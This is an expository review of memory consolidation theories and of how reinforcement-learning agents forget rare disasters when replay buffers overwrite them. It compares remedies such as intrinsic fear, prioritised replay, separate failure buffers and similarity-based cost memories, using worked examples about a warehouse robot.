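Repetition is only one sign that an experience is worth learning from. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue that the value of learning from an experience depends on how predictable it is. They propose this as a revision of complementary learning systems theory, which had assumed that more consolidation is better.

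One model of memory consolidation has a "notebook" that stores each experience immediately, like the hippocampus, and a "student" network that learns slowly from the notebook's replays, like the neocortex. The experiences come from a "teacher" that follows a fixed rule and adds some noise. In one set of simulations, the notebook held 100 experiences and replayed them repeatedly. The student kept improving when the teacher was noiseless, but when there was noise it improved for a while and then got worse at predicting new cases, because it had begun to memorise the noise in the stored experiences. With a very noisy teacher, any consolidation could make those predictions worse.

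Sun and colleagues propose generalisation-optimised consolidation, in which the brain stops consolidating a relationship once further replay would make predictions worse. The rest of the experience stays in the hippocampus. In their example, a girl who spends a day at a lake should consolidate the fact that fresh strawberries taste sweet, but not the coincidence that her father's shirt matched their colour. She may remember the shirt for years, but that memory will still depend on her hippocampus.

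On this theory, rare events can still be consolidated. Sun and colleagues predict that "rare gems from a wise source" should consolidate better than misinformation heard often. A fact can also be arbitrary yet perfectly predictable, such as Paris being the capital of France. If ramps are reliably slippery when wet, the lesson from the robot's crash belongs in the slow learner, even if it rarely rains.

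It is hard to judge from one crash how predictable such crashes are. Sun and colleagues suggest that a system could set some experiences aside and stop learning when its predictions for them start to get worse. But the robot can't both learn from its only crash and set it aside as a test. They also suggest judging predictability from the statistics of many examples, or from how fast the student learns at first. One example provides little evidence, so the robot would need outside knowledge, perhaps from an engineer who tells it that wet metal is slippery. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a brain might use frequency as a rough guide to predictability, in which case it would miss experiences that are rare but predictable. They add that extreme errors in regulating consolidation could be related to post-traumatic stress disorder.

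Predictability also depends on what the learner can perceive. Crashes on the ramp appear random to a robot with no wetness sensor. Sun and colleagues show that an unseen cause affects learning in much the same way as noise, so under the theory, the crash would stay in the notebook. If the robot had a wetness sensor, it should consolidate the same crash.

How much a rare disaster counts depends on how the designer scores it. The student is trained to minimise its average squared error over the situations it might meet. If one trip in 1,000 is on a wet ramp, and the student predicts 1 when the outcome is a crash scored at −100, that mistake adds 101² / 1,000, or about 10, to the average. Being wrong by 1 on every trip would add 1. If the designer scores the crash as −1, as Mnih's Atari system would, the same mistake adds 0.004, and correcting it would barely reduce the average.

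Squared error treats false alarms and missed dangers alike, however. If the crash was a fluke and the student learns to expect −100 on every wet ramp, it pays the same price for each wrong prediction. This lacks the asymmetry of animal fear, which persists after evidence of safety. (Sun and colleagues leave reinforcement learning, where predictions lead to actions, for future work.)

A memory of a crash that stays in the notebook lasts only as long as the notebook does. Removing the notebook from the model erases memories of unpredictable experiences, whether old or new, while memories of predictable ones increasingly survive as consolidation proceeds. A replay buffer that overwrites its oldest entries gradually causes the same loss in an agent. Sun and colleagues assume that the hippocampus keeps unpredictable memories permanently. If an engineer uses their rule for the slow learner without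 also providing a permanent store, the agent will lose the experiences that the rule keeps out of the slow learner.

### Predictive forgetting

In *Why the Brain Consolidates*, Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026) extend Sun and colleagues' work on when consolidation should stop by asking how it should change the memory trace itself. They propose predictive forgetting, which removes details that do not help to predict an outcome. After a visit to a restaurant, for example, the neocortex would lose the details of the lighting but keep whatever predicted the quality of the meal.

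They define this with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Let X be the original experience, Z the stored trace and Y the outcome to predict. Consolidation should reduce I(X; Z | Y), the information the trace holds about the experience beyond what the outcome accounts for. It should also preserve I(Y; Z), the information the trace holds about the outcome, to within a small tolerance. They show that reducing I(X; Z | Y) lowers an upper limit on how much worse a network does on new cases than on its training cases.

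That tolerance could be dangerous for a rare lesson. Suppose the outcome is whether the robot crashes, and it crashes on one trip in 1,000. Knowing perfectly which trips will end in a crash provides only about 0.011 bits of information per trip, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. With a tolerance of 0.02 bits, consolidation could delete everything the robot knows about the warning signs and still meet the definition. Making the crash ten times as damaging would change nothing, because mutual information depends on how likely outcomes are, not how bad they are. Fountas and colleagues do not discuss this case, and a designer could avoid the problem by giving damaging outcomes more weight.

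Another problem is that, in their simulations, a small network learned from known outcomes how to refine stored traces, then worked from the traces alone. What it kept therefore depended on what had mattered before. If the robot's first crash on a wet floor comes after that training, the network will not have learned to treat wetness as important. Once it has removed information about wetness from a trace, further processing of that trace cannot recover it.

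The approach worked well on ordinary tasks. Replaying refined traces improved the accuracy of large image-recognition networks, which otherwise tended to memorise noise, but made little difference to small ones. Fountas and colleagues also applied the approach to Llama-3-8B, a language model, as it solved school mathematics problems. The refining network rewrote the model's cache, its working store of the text processed so far. The model did almost as well on new problems as on those it had trained on, while the gap widened for an ordinary fine-tuned version. None of these tasks contained a rare outcome much worse than the others.

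Like Sun and colleagues, they allow that the hippocampus may keep the full episode. They also acknowledge that emotionally salient memories may partly bypass the process through the amygdala. One-off disasters therefore fall largely outside the theory, at least in animals. The theory would apply in full to an agent with no amygdala and no separate store of episodes.

### Context-driven replay

*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* presents the theory most favourable to replaying a single disaster, a model that does not calculate which memories are useful. The model links each experience to its context, a running blend of recent events. During rest, it reactivates one item, which brings back that item's context, which in turn brings back another item from around the same time. Each step of replay slightly strengthens the links it uses.

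Salience and recent activity have opposite effects on replay. The model links salient items to their context faster, whether they are rewarding, punishing or just new. But at the start of each replay, it suppresses items in proportion to how active they were in the preceding waking period. An item that was twice as active during the day is half as likely to begin a replay that night. This suppression prevents the strongest memories from getting the most replay and becoming stronger still, so weaker and older memories are replayed too.

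On this theory, the crash forms strong links when it happens. The robot then avoids the shortcut, so the memory is seldom active and escapes suppression. The memory of the safe path is increasingly suppressed as the robot uses that path, which leaves more room for the crash to be replayed.

This would help only to a limited extent. During the model's sleep, replay can start from any item, so the crash competes with every other memory that has been inactive lately. Salience mainly makes a replay that is already near the crash more likely to reach it. It also speeds up learning only for the salient item, not for the items that led up to it. The robot might therefore remember the crash vividly but the puddle at the top of the ramp no better than any other puddle. Replay could make up for some of this. In the model's simulations, a larger reward at the end of a track made backward replay from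 the reward more frequent, but not forward replay. If a crash has the same effect, the robot would often replay, in reverse, the steps that led to it.

The model does not store values either. It can preserve the association between the ramp and the crash, but some other system has to use that association to choose the longer route. In one simulation, a second copy of the model, trained only on the first copy's sleep replays, learned the order of events in the original sequence, so such knowledge can at least pass to another learner. The reward simulations support the model's treatment of salience, but applying that treatment to punishment is a prediction.

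### Where the theories disagree

*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* describes a situation in which its model and Mattar and Daw's make different predictions. If an animal has no choice of path, the size of a reward cannot affect what it does. Gain is then zero, so Mattar and Daw's model predicts that reward will not affect replay, while the context model predicts that it still will. The same test would work with a disaster that the agent could not have avoided. A gain-based agent would never replay the disaster, while a context-driven agent would replay it as much as any other.

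The theories also conflict over repetition, which opens the recall gate but leads to suppression in the context model. Recordings provide some support for both predictions, since Huelin Gorriz's rats replayed the much-repeated track more at first and less after a return visit. The gain and context accounts may likewise each describe replay at different times. Wimmer and colleagues found that people's replay served planning before a choice and favoured neglected paths afterwards. An agent's designer could also combine the two accounts, but would have to decide how to divide replay between them.

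| Theory | What it predicts for one disaster | A test in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain and need | The agent replays it only when it might otherwise repeat the mistake, and only if a record survives | Make the disaster unavoidable: the agent should not replay it |
| Recall-gated consolidation | It never enters long-term memory | Repeat it before the short-term trace fades: the lesson should now last |
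| Generalisation-optimised consolidation | The slow learner keeps it only if its cause is predictable | Remove the sensor that detects the cause: deleting the raw episode should now erase the lesson |
| Predictive forgetting | The warning signs last only if they predict the outcomes used in training | Leave harm out of those outcomes: the warning signs should disappear |
| Context-driven replay | The agent goes on replaying it while it is busy elsewhere | Add more practice on the safe path: the disaster's share of replay should rise |

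## How disasters drop out of a replay buffer

The usual replay buffer follows none of these theories. Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) report in *Endpoint Replay* that nearly every deep reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains on stored experience still samples uniformly from a million-step buffer, as the early Atari agents did.

This recipe can trap an agent in a loop. The warehouse robot crashes on the wet ramp, trains on the crash and learns to avoid the ramp. Because it stops crashing, uneventful trips fill the buffer and eventually overwrite the crash. With no example left to correct it, the network's estimate for the wet ramp drifts as the network learns other things. If the estimate drifts high enough, the robot drives down the wet ramp and crashes again, restarting the loop.

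In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) named the problem after Sisyphus, who had to roll the same boulder uphill forever. Solomon's dogs kept avoiding the shock even after they stopped collecting evidence about it. A network, by contrast, needs examples of a disaster to keep avoiding it, and successful avoidance removes those examples from its replay buffer.

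### Eight draws, then none

Suppose the robot's buffer holds a million steps and the robot trains on a batch of 32 after every four steps. That makes eight draws for each step it takes. The crash stays in the buffer for the next million steps, with a one-in-a-million chance at each draw, so the expected number of times the robot replays it is

(32 / 4) × 1,000,000 × (1 / 1,000,000) = 8

The robot makes 250,000 updates in that time, and about eight of them include the crash. If it takes 10,000 steps a day, it will replay the crash every 12 or 13 days and lose it after 100. Luck matters too, since about 4 per cent of crashes will get three draws or fewer. (A crash that happens while the buffer is still filling does better, because it has less competition at first. One at step 100,000 would get about 19 draws.)

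Eight draws may correct the network's estimate only partly. Suppose the small network with a ramp weight and a wetness weight scores a delivery as 1 and a crash as −1, and frequent dry trips keep the ramp weight at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each replay of the crash removes a tenth of the remaining error in the estimate for the wet ramp. Eight replays remove 57 per cent of the error, which lowers the estimate from 1 to about −0.14. If waiting is worth 0, the robot will avoid the wet ramp by only a small margin.

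Learning from a crash is even harder if the decisive mistake came well before it. Suppose the robot took a wrong turn and then slid helplessly for ten steps. Q-learning passes the effect of the crash back one transition at a time, and each transition takes 125,000 steps on average to be drawn from the buffer. Drawing all ten in the right order would take about 1.25 million steps, by which time the buffer has overwritten the whole episode. A network can shorten this by generalising between similar states. Replaying the slide in reverse, as rats often do with their runs, would pass the effect back in one sweep.

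### Larger penalties and larger buffers

A larger penalty helps while the crash is in the buffer. With a penalty of −100, the same eight replays would bring the estimate down to about −56. But the penalty affects training only through the stored reward, so once the buffer has overwritten that step, no later update depends on how large the penalty was. The estimate has further to drift, but it can cover that distance quickly.

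Suppose the wetness sensor also responds on level floors, where driving in the wet is harmless. Each trip over a wet level floor then moves the wetness weight a tenth of the way back to zero. If the robot had fully learned the crash, with a wetness weight of −101, its estimate for the wet ramp after *n* such trips is

1 − 101 × 0.9ⁿ

This rises above zero on the 44th trip. Making the penalty ten times as large, at −1,000, delays that by 22 trips, to the 66th. A bigger network could learn that wetness matters only on ramps, but it needs examples of both wet ramps and wet floors.

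An engineer could instead stop overwriting and sample uniformly from everything the robot has ever done. This would keep the crash available, but its share of the store would shrink. When the store holds a million steps, the robot replays the crash once every 125,000 steps. At 100 million, it does so once every 12.5 million steps, while it keeps making harmless trips across wet floors at the usual rate. Making the penalty ten times larger would offset a tenfold dilution, but the store would keep growing while the penalty stayed fixed.

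Lipton and colleagues make the same point in general terms. States that the agent no longer visits will eventually make up a vanishing share of its training, whether the network trains on its latest experience, a recent window or a uniform sample of everything. Panahi and colleagues add that storing everything can be impractical, and that less useful early experience may dominate the buffer. Their method compresses the buffer by a factor of 10 to 50 with little loss of performance. It is meant to reach about as far back as an ordinary large buffer, so it would save space but wouldn't keep a crash for much longer.

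### Agents that kept falling

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to the position, so standing higher earns more. But a player who goes past 1 falls off and the game ends. The best policy is to move right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above.

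They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of agent that Mnih and colleagues had built for Atari games. It quickly found a nearly optimal threshold, but as training continued, it swung between that policy and one that always moved right. The rate of falls settled at a constant level despite further training.

The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but a DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times and settled at a constant rate of failure.

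These experiments show that a DQN can keep repeating a disaster it had learned to avoid, but the evidence about the cause is weaker. In Adventure Seeker the agent failed both with and without a replay buffer, so overwriting cannot be the whole explanation. The reward also rises all the way to the edge, which encourages a network to generalise in the wrong direction. Lipton and colleagues also tried methods that replayed failures more often, which should have helped if missing examples were the only problem, but these did no better than the ordinary DQN.

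### A second network that learns fear

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to estimate the probability that a state will soon lead to catastrophe. It requires a way to detect a catastrophe once it has happened, such as an impact sensor on a car. After each catastrophe, the agent adds the last few states before it to a list of danger states and the earlier states of that episode to a list of safe ones. The second network trains on batches drawn half from each list.

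The lists cover all of training, so old disasters do not drop out. Danger states always fill half of each batch, so they keep their influence even when disasters become rare.

The main network then learns from a changed target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ d(s′)

Here d(s′) is the predicted probability of catastrophe from the new state, and λ, the fear factor, sets its weight. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so a state with a predicted danger of 0.5 incurred a penalty of 20 points, far more than the player could earn in one turn. The agent recalculates this penalty at every update, including updates on uneventful steps near the edge. The penalty can therefore persist after every recorded fall has left the buffer, provided that the agent still trains on states near the danger.

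The danger zone has to be wide enough to leave the agent time to react. In Cart-Pole, some danger networks trained on only the last five states before a failure predicted a high probability of danger only in those five states, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues widened the zone to 20 states.

Fear could also make an agent too timid, so they worked out a limit on the reward it would lose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. Fear costs that policy at most λ on each of those steps, or λε per step on average. An agent that maximises reward minus fear must do at least as well on that measure, and its actual reward can only be higher. Therefore

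average reward with fear ≥ best possible average reward − λε

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, it could lose up to 0.4 per step, so the guarantee is weak if the best route runs beside a cliff.

The bound assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the changed rewards, which a network that forgets may fail to do. If the agent also has to learn the danger network, the bound loosens with that network's errors and with any shift in the states the agent visits between updates. The bound limits lost reward but doesn't limit the number of disasters.

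In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, some survived for millions of steps after only a few hundred failures.

The Atari results are harder to read as evidence about forgetting. Lipton and colleagues' 2018 revision covers three games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, with a danger zone of five states and λ = 0.5. Agents with fear scored higher in all three. But in Seaquest, where the player shoots fish underwater, the agent with fear lost lives at about the same rate as an ordinary DQN. It lost fewer early on, then more in exchange for a higher score. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary DQN scored zero over a few thousand episodes, while the agent with fear improved rapidly, so its advantage was in finding a good policy in the first place. In Asteroids, fear brought a clear improvement.

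### Agents without a buffer

Many agents have no replay buffer. An on-policy agent learns only from its current policy's actions and discards each batch of experience after using it. It has even less protection against the loop, because the record of a crash disappears almost immediately.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found the problem in A3C, an on-policy method, playing Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched and blocked every such move, and then a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over. In a comparison run, the blocking stopped but the penalties continued. The agent mostly avoided catastrophes but never stopped causing them, even though the penalty was greater than any reward it could earn in an episode.

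To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe. They tested it with learning on and off, and with and without randomness in its choice of moves.

| Attempts per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Moves chosen partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent stopped attempting catastrophic moves when learning was turned off and it always made its most probable move. When it chose moves the same way but kept learning, it attempted a catastrophic move about once in 13 episodes. Even after the ordinary agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

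Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was forgetting and had to relearn. That seems likely, although switching off learning would also remove any other instability caused by training. Random moves may have helped the learning agent by occasionally reminding it that a move was catastrophic before that move became its first choice.

In their figures, catastrophes fell from one in 166 observations early in training to about one in 100,000 after the agent had learned to avoid them. The same drop in a million-step buffer would cut the number of stored catastrophes from about 6,000 to 10.

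They also trained a DQN on Space Invaders, with a buffer of a million steps and batches of 32, and its catastrophes did not appear to be disappearing either. But its training capped every penalty at −1, so a catastrophe may sometimes have been worth the penalty.

Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) directly compared agents with and without a replay buffer in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They taught simulated cars four kinds of parking, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, an on-policy method with no replay buffer, lost its skill at perpendicular parking, the first task, as soon as the second began. SAC, which had a million-step buffer, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. By then, newer data had overwritten half of the perpendicular parking data, and the remaining half made up a quarter of the buffer.

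The timing fits the buffer explanation that Nolle and colleagues propose, though SAC and PPO also differ in other ways. When they mixed all four tasks throughout training, each method did about as well as when it learned a single task, so the networks had enough capacity for all four. However, the old skill disappeared because the researchers changed the task, not because the cars had learned to avoid something.

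Adding a buffer to an on-policy agent is not a simple fix because, as Nolle and colleagues point out, the stored steps would come from outdated policies and might push the current policy in the wrong direction.

### The loop in recent systems

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) describe the same loop in a network that predicts danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, they trained the network to tell whether a simulated four-legged robot was about to fail. They argue that as the robot improves, its failures become rarer, so the network trains mostly on safe examples and can forget failures it has already seen. They give this as a reason for storing unsafe examples separately. Lipton's danger network would have the same weakness if it drew its examples from an ordinary buffer.

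Sometimes the agent never collects the examples. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot whose buffer contains only the actions of a cautious policy, which may never grasp the bag it is meant to handle. The network that estimates safety then has little basis for predicting what happens when another policy drags the bag along the table.

*Enhancing PPO with Trajectory-Aware Hybrid Policies* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that a first-in-first-out buffer with uniform sampling preserves catastrophic behaviour "to some extent", so an agent can concentrate on its successes without forgetting its disasters. This is true only while the disasters are recent. Once the agent has behaved well for long enough to refill the buffer, the buffer no longer contains them.

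Discarding old failures can also be useful. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains language models to recover from unsafe reasoning. It stores the beginning of each unsafe chain of reasoning, up to the point where it first goes wrong. When the store is full, it overwrites the oldest examples to keep the collection close to the mistakes the current model makes. But if the model stops making a particular mistake, newer mistakes will eventually push out every example of it.

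A similar cycle can occur even when no records are lost. Many safe-learning methods subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent breaks a safety limit, and adjust the penalty's weight during training. *SGPC* (2026) explains that the weight falls while the agent stays within the limit, until the reward outweighs the penalty and the agent may break the limit again.

Protecting old skills does not necessarily keep an agent safe. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested on-policy agents controlling simulated robots. One robot had to stay below a speed limit while losing or regaining a leg every million steps. Existing methods generally failed to obey the safety limits and prevent forgetting at the same time.

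### When the loop does not arise

A learner that stores its values in a table does not have this problem, as Lipton and colleagues note, because the value of the wet ramp does not change until the robot goes there again. But most realistic tasks have too many states for a table.

Freezing the policy also prevents forgetting, as the zero in Saunders and colleagues' results shows. But a frozen agent cannot learn about new dangers, and once training resumes, it can forget again.

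Finally, a lesson can last if the hazard stays common enough to keep supplying examples. Saunders and colleagues' Space Invaders agent still chose 1 per cent of its moves at random late in training. Suppose the warehouse robot does the same and reaches the top of the wet ramp once every 1,000 steps, where it can go down or turn back. Half of its random choices there will send it down, which makes about five crashes in every million steps. The buffer will hold about five crashes at any time and the robot will replay them about 40 times per million steps, but it maintains the lesson by continuing to crash. Near misses could also maintain the lesson, with much less damage, if the designer gives even a harmless skid a negative reward.

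## Biasing replay toward rare dangers

The warehouse robot's designer can help it remember that wet ramps are dangerous, without more crashes, by biasing replay. The designer can change which experiences the robot stores, which it evicts when the buffer is full, or which it samples for training. All three decisions matter, because no sampling rule can recover a crash that the buffer has overwritten, and storing the crash permanently does little good if the robot almost never trains on it.

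### Sampling by surprise

The best-known method changes only the sampling. Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed that an agent should replay an experience more often when its prediction error is large. Each stored step *i* has a priority

pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

where δᵢ is the prediction error from the last time the agent trained on that step. The small constant ε gives even perfectly predicted steps some chance of selection. The probability of drawing the step is

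P(i) = pᵢᵅ / Σₖ pₖᵅ

The exponent α, which is not the learning rate here, sets how strongly priority affects which steps are replayed. When α is 0, every step is equally likely to be replayed, and when α is 1, a step's chance of being replayed is proportional to its priority. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives these formulas as the standard method.

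Suppose α is 0.6, the crash has an error of 100, and every other step has an error of 0.1. The robot will draw the crash (100 / 0.1)^0.6 ≈ 63 times as often as any other step. Once training has reduced the crash's error to 0.01, the robot will draw it only (0.01 / 0.1)^0.6 ≈ 0.25 times as often. Prioritizing by error therefore favors the crash only while the robot is still learning from it.

Prioritised sampling helps at first. With uniform sampling from a million-step buffer, the robot drew the crash about eight times before the buffer overwrote it. If each draw removes a tenth of the remaining error, eight draws reduce an error of 100 to 43. Prioritised sampling would give about 56 draws in the same period and reduce the error to about 0.3. But the buffer would still overwrite the crash at the same time.

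The lesson can also fade while the crash is still in the buffer. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) points out that an agent updates a step's error only when it replays that step. If training on wet level floors raises the robot's estimate for the wet ramp, the crash keeps its old priority, based on an error of 0.01, until the robot draws it again. At a quarter of the usual rate, that takes about 500,000 steps on average. In the earlier example, 44 trips across wet floors were enough to undo the lesson.

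Prioritised replay at least responds to single events, unlike the averaging rule that best fitted rats' choices. Schaul and colleagues found that it substantially improved scores in most of 57 Atari games, but an agent can score well while repeating a rare disaster.

### How importance weights cancel the bias

Replaying some outcomes more often than they happen can distort an agent's estimates. With the full penalty of −100, the robot without a wetness sensor should value its ramp at −0.01. If it replays each crash ten times as often as each delivery, its estimate will settle at about −8.3.

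Schaul and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by an importance weight:

wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))ᵝ

N is the number of stored steps, and β sets the strength of the correction. (The agent also divides every weight by the largest one, so that no update grows.) When β is 1, a step's average influence on training is its chance of selection times its weight:

P(i) × 1 / (N × P(i)) = 1 / N

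The robot draws the crash 63 times as often as it would under uniform sampling, but each draw counts for a sixty-third as much, so the crash has the same influence on the estimate on average. Many small updates may still be steadier than a few large ones.

A partial correction keeps some of the emphasis. With β at 0.4, the crash would have about 12 times the influence of another step with the same gradient. Schaul and colleagues raise β during training so that it reaches 1 only at the end. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes how the correction slows learning from the steps that the method highlights. This schedule is also poorly suited to rare dangers, because the emphasis disappears late in training, when a competent agent has almost stopped producing new examples of them.

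The correction matters most when the robot can't sense wetness. With a working sensor, extra crash replays mainly help it learn sooner.

### Surprise that learning cannot remove

Some outcomes stay surprising however much an agent learns. A sampler based on prediction error will keep replaying them. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* with a bandit task, where an agent chooses among options with random payoffs.

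The method separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average squared error that would remain with the best possible prediction. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that learning can remove, and it equals the squared distance between the agent's estimate and the true average. The method bases replay priority on the logarithm of the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate both, it trains several networks that each predict a range of outcomes. Disagreement among the networks suggests that there is more to learn.

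This gives sensible answers for ordinary noise, but it has an awkward consequence for danger. Suppose the robot values the ramp at 1, unaware that a fraction *p* of trips end in a crash worth −100. The true average is 1 − 101p, so the ratio is

(101p)² / (101² × p × (1 − p)) = p / (1 − p)

The ratio is 1 if half of all trips end in a crash, and about 0.001 if one in a thousand does. The size of the penalty cancels out, so a crash a hundred times as damaging would get no more priority. The method suits dangers whose cause the robot can perceive, since *p* is then close to 1 whenever the cause is present. It helps little with unpredictable hazards.

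Carrasco-Davis and colleagues' method outperformed the alternatives on 57 Atari games. Like the original tests of prioritised replay, this comparison measured scores, not safety violations.

### Surprise about harm

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) applies prioritised replay to simulated driving, where dangerous moments are rare. The agent learns to predict reward and cost separately. Reward comes mainly from making progress at a suitable speed. Cost measures risk to road users, calculated from the probability of a collision and the harm it would do. On most steps the cost is close to zero, so uniform sampling rarely picks steps that help the agent learn about danger.

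Their priority combines the two prediction errors:

priority = ωᵣ × |reward error| + ω_c × |cost error|

The weights ωᵣ and ω_c add up to 1, and the larger error gets the larger weight. If the reward error is 0.5 and the cost error is 2, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the priority is 1.7.

Li and Okhrin trained their agents on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded in American cities and tested them on 75 others. Under the strictest cost limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 with prioritised replay and 0.165 without it. An agent trained with no cost signal scored 0.398. Prioritised replay lowered this risk in five of six comparisons. The exception was an agent that considered only its own safety (0.157 with it, 0.128 without). These averages are estimates of risk rather than collision counts, and the results varied widely around them.

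One test scenario put the car behind a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic. The agent without prioritised replay tried to overtake, while the full version stayed behind.

This is the best evidence here that biased sampling can make an agent safer, but it concerns learning about danger and offers little evidence about remembering it. The priority still depends on error, so it falls once the agent can predict the harm. Li and Okhrin also use importance weights that approach full correction for the biased sampling. A priority based on the recorded harm would stay high after the agent had learned to predict it, but the agent would also keep replaying something it already knew.

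### Giving failures their own buffer

Ju and colleagues store their four-legged robot's unsafe examples in a separate buffer, so safe steps cannot push them out. This buffer supplies four-fifths of each training batch for the network that predicts danger, even after falls become rare and the network has learned to predict them. Lipton's fear model used a similar arrangement.

The network learns to predict whether the robot will fall within a set number of steps. Among the unsafe examples, training gives the most weight to those closest to a fall. When the experimenters pushed the robot on flat ground, the network mistook 8 per cent of episodes that ended in a fall for safe ones, compared with 17 per cent for an existing fall predictor. On uneven ground, the figures were 18 and 25 per cent. The network also gave more warning on flat ground, about 30 steps compared with 12, or 0.6 seconds compared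 with 0.24 at 50 steps a second.

Ju and colleagues then used the network to adjust the robot's actions. When they added frequent random errors to those actions, an ordinary policy almost always failed, while theirs still completed many runs. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the separate buffers, because the systems also differed in other ways.

A designer can instead keep one collection and change the rule for eviction. Khanda, Baqar and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Crystallization for Autonomous AI Agent Learning in Dynamic Environments*, give every experience a stability score, which affects both how long the buffer keeps it and how fast the agent learns from it. Stability grows with prediction error, with the errors of similar experiences, and with novelty, defined as

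novelty = exp(−n / Z)

where *n* is how often the agent has taken that action in that state and Z is a constant. If the robot never repeats the crash, *n* stays at 1, so novelty goes on protecting the record after the error has gone.

Another part of the design could weaken the memory of the crash, because stability decays when the buffer holds a nearly identical step with a very different reward. A crash on a ramp that the robot has usually driven down safely meets that condition, unless wetness makes the two states different enough. Khanda and colleagues report 67 to 80 per cent less forgetting across sequences of games and robot tasks, but those tasks did not test memory for rare accidents.

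Some recent designs lean the other way. *CraniMem* (2026) describes a text memory for language-model agents that deliberately favours repetition. It keeps recent snippets in a first-in-first-out buffer and scores them for transfer to long-term memory:

replay score = base utility × (1 + α × frequency bonus)

The bonus grows when the same people or things recur and when the agent keeps accessing the snippet. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and α is 1. A routine note with a utility of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.75 scores 0.7 and passes. A warning with a higher utility of 0.5 but no repetition scores only 0.5, so it misses the threshold and the buffer eventually discards it. The warning could still pass if its base utility reflected how serious it was.

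Even a system designed for safety can favour successes in replay. *Safe Obstacle-Free Guidance of Space Manipulators in Debris Removal Missions* (2025) trains a robotic arm with a priority buffer for the best half of its episodes, ranked by success and reward. The arm draws on this buffer most when it succeeds less than 40 per cent of the time, and not at all above 80 per cent. This makes sense early in training, when successes may be rare, but it does nothing to preserve the worst failures, which remain only in the ordinary buffer.

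### A memory modelled on flashbulb memories

Flashbulb memories are unusually vivid memories of shocking events. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) modeled an agent's memory of unsafe states on these.

Agents trained to limit a cost tend to underestimate it, because an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost will often pick one whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose two actions each truly cost 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower of the two estimates averages 9.

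Their method, called MICE, adds an extra cost to any state that resembles a stored unsafe one. It finds the ten nearest stored states and scores each of them:

similarity = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

MICE takes the square root of the total and rescales it to get the extra cost. Before rescaling, an exact match with one stored crash gives 1, a state at a distance of 0.1 from that crash gives 0.3, and exact matches with ten crashes give about 3.2. One crash therefore counts for nearly a third as much as ten, so rare events get more weight than they would in a plain sum.

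In four simulated tasks with a speed limit, Gao and colleagues report no constraint violations at any point in training. In four navigation tasks, their agents broke the limits less than the alternatives did while earning similar or better rewards. General pessimism does not explain the result, because the agents performed worse when the researchers replaced the memory with a fixed extra cost. A fixed cost of 5 also led to more violations than a fixed cost of 3.

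MICE's memory is less like flashbulb memory in how long it lasts. It stores only the unsafe states that the agent visited in the previous round of training, so that it stays relevant to the agent's current behaviour. If the agent avoids a hazard for a whole round, the hazard drops out of the memory, and the loop can begin again. Gao and colleagues suggest that the memory helps against catastrophic forgetting, but under this rule it can help only with hazards the agent still encounters.

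### What the extra weight costs

Training mostly on failures inflates an agent's estimate of danger. Suppose 1 per cent of a robot's states lead to a fall, but 80 per cent of its training examples do. In the training data, the odds of a fall are (80 / 20) / (1 / 99) = 396 times too high. A state with a real risk of one in a thousand will look like a 28 per cent risk. The designer can correct this by dividing the predicted odds by 396, but only if they know how common falls are, and that rate changes as the robot improves.

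Gao and colleagues include a correction of this kind in MICE, which compares its estimated costs with those the agent actually incurs and reduces the extra cost when the estimates are too high. It also shrinks the extra cost as training continues. This keeps the estimates accurate but lets the agent's added caution fade.

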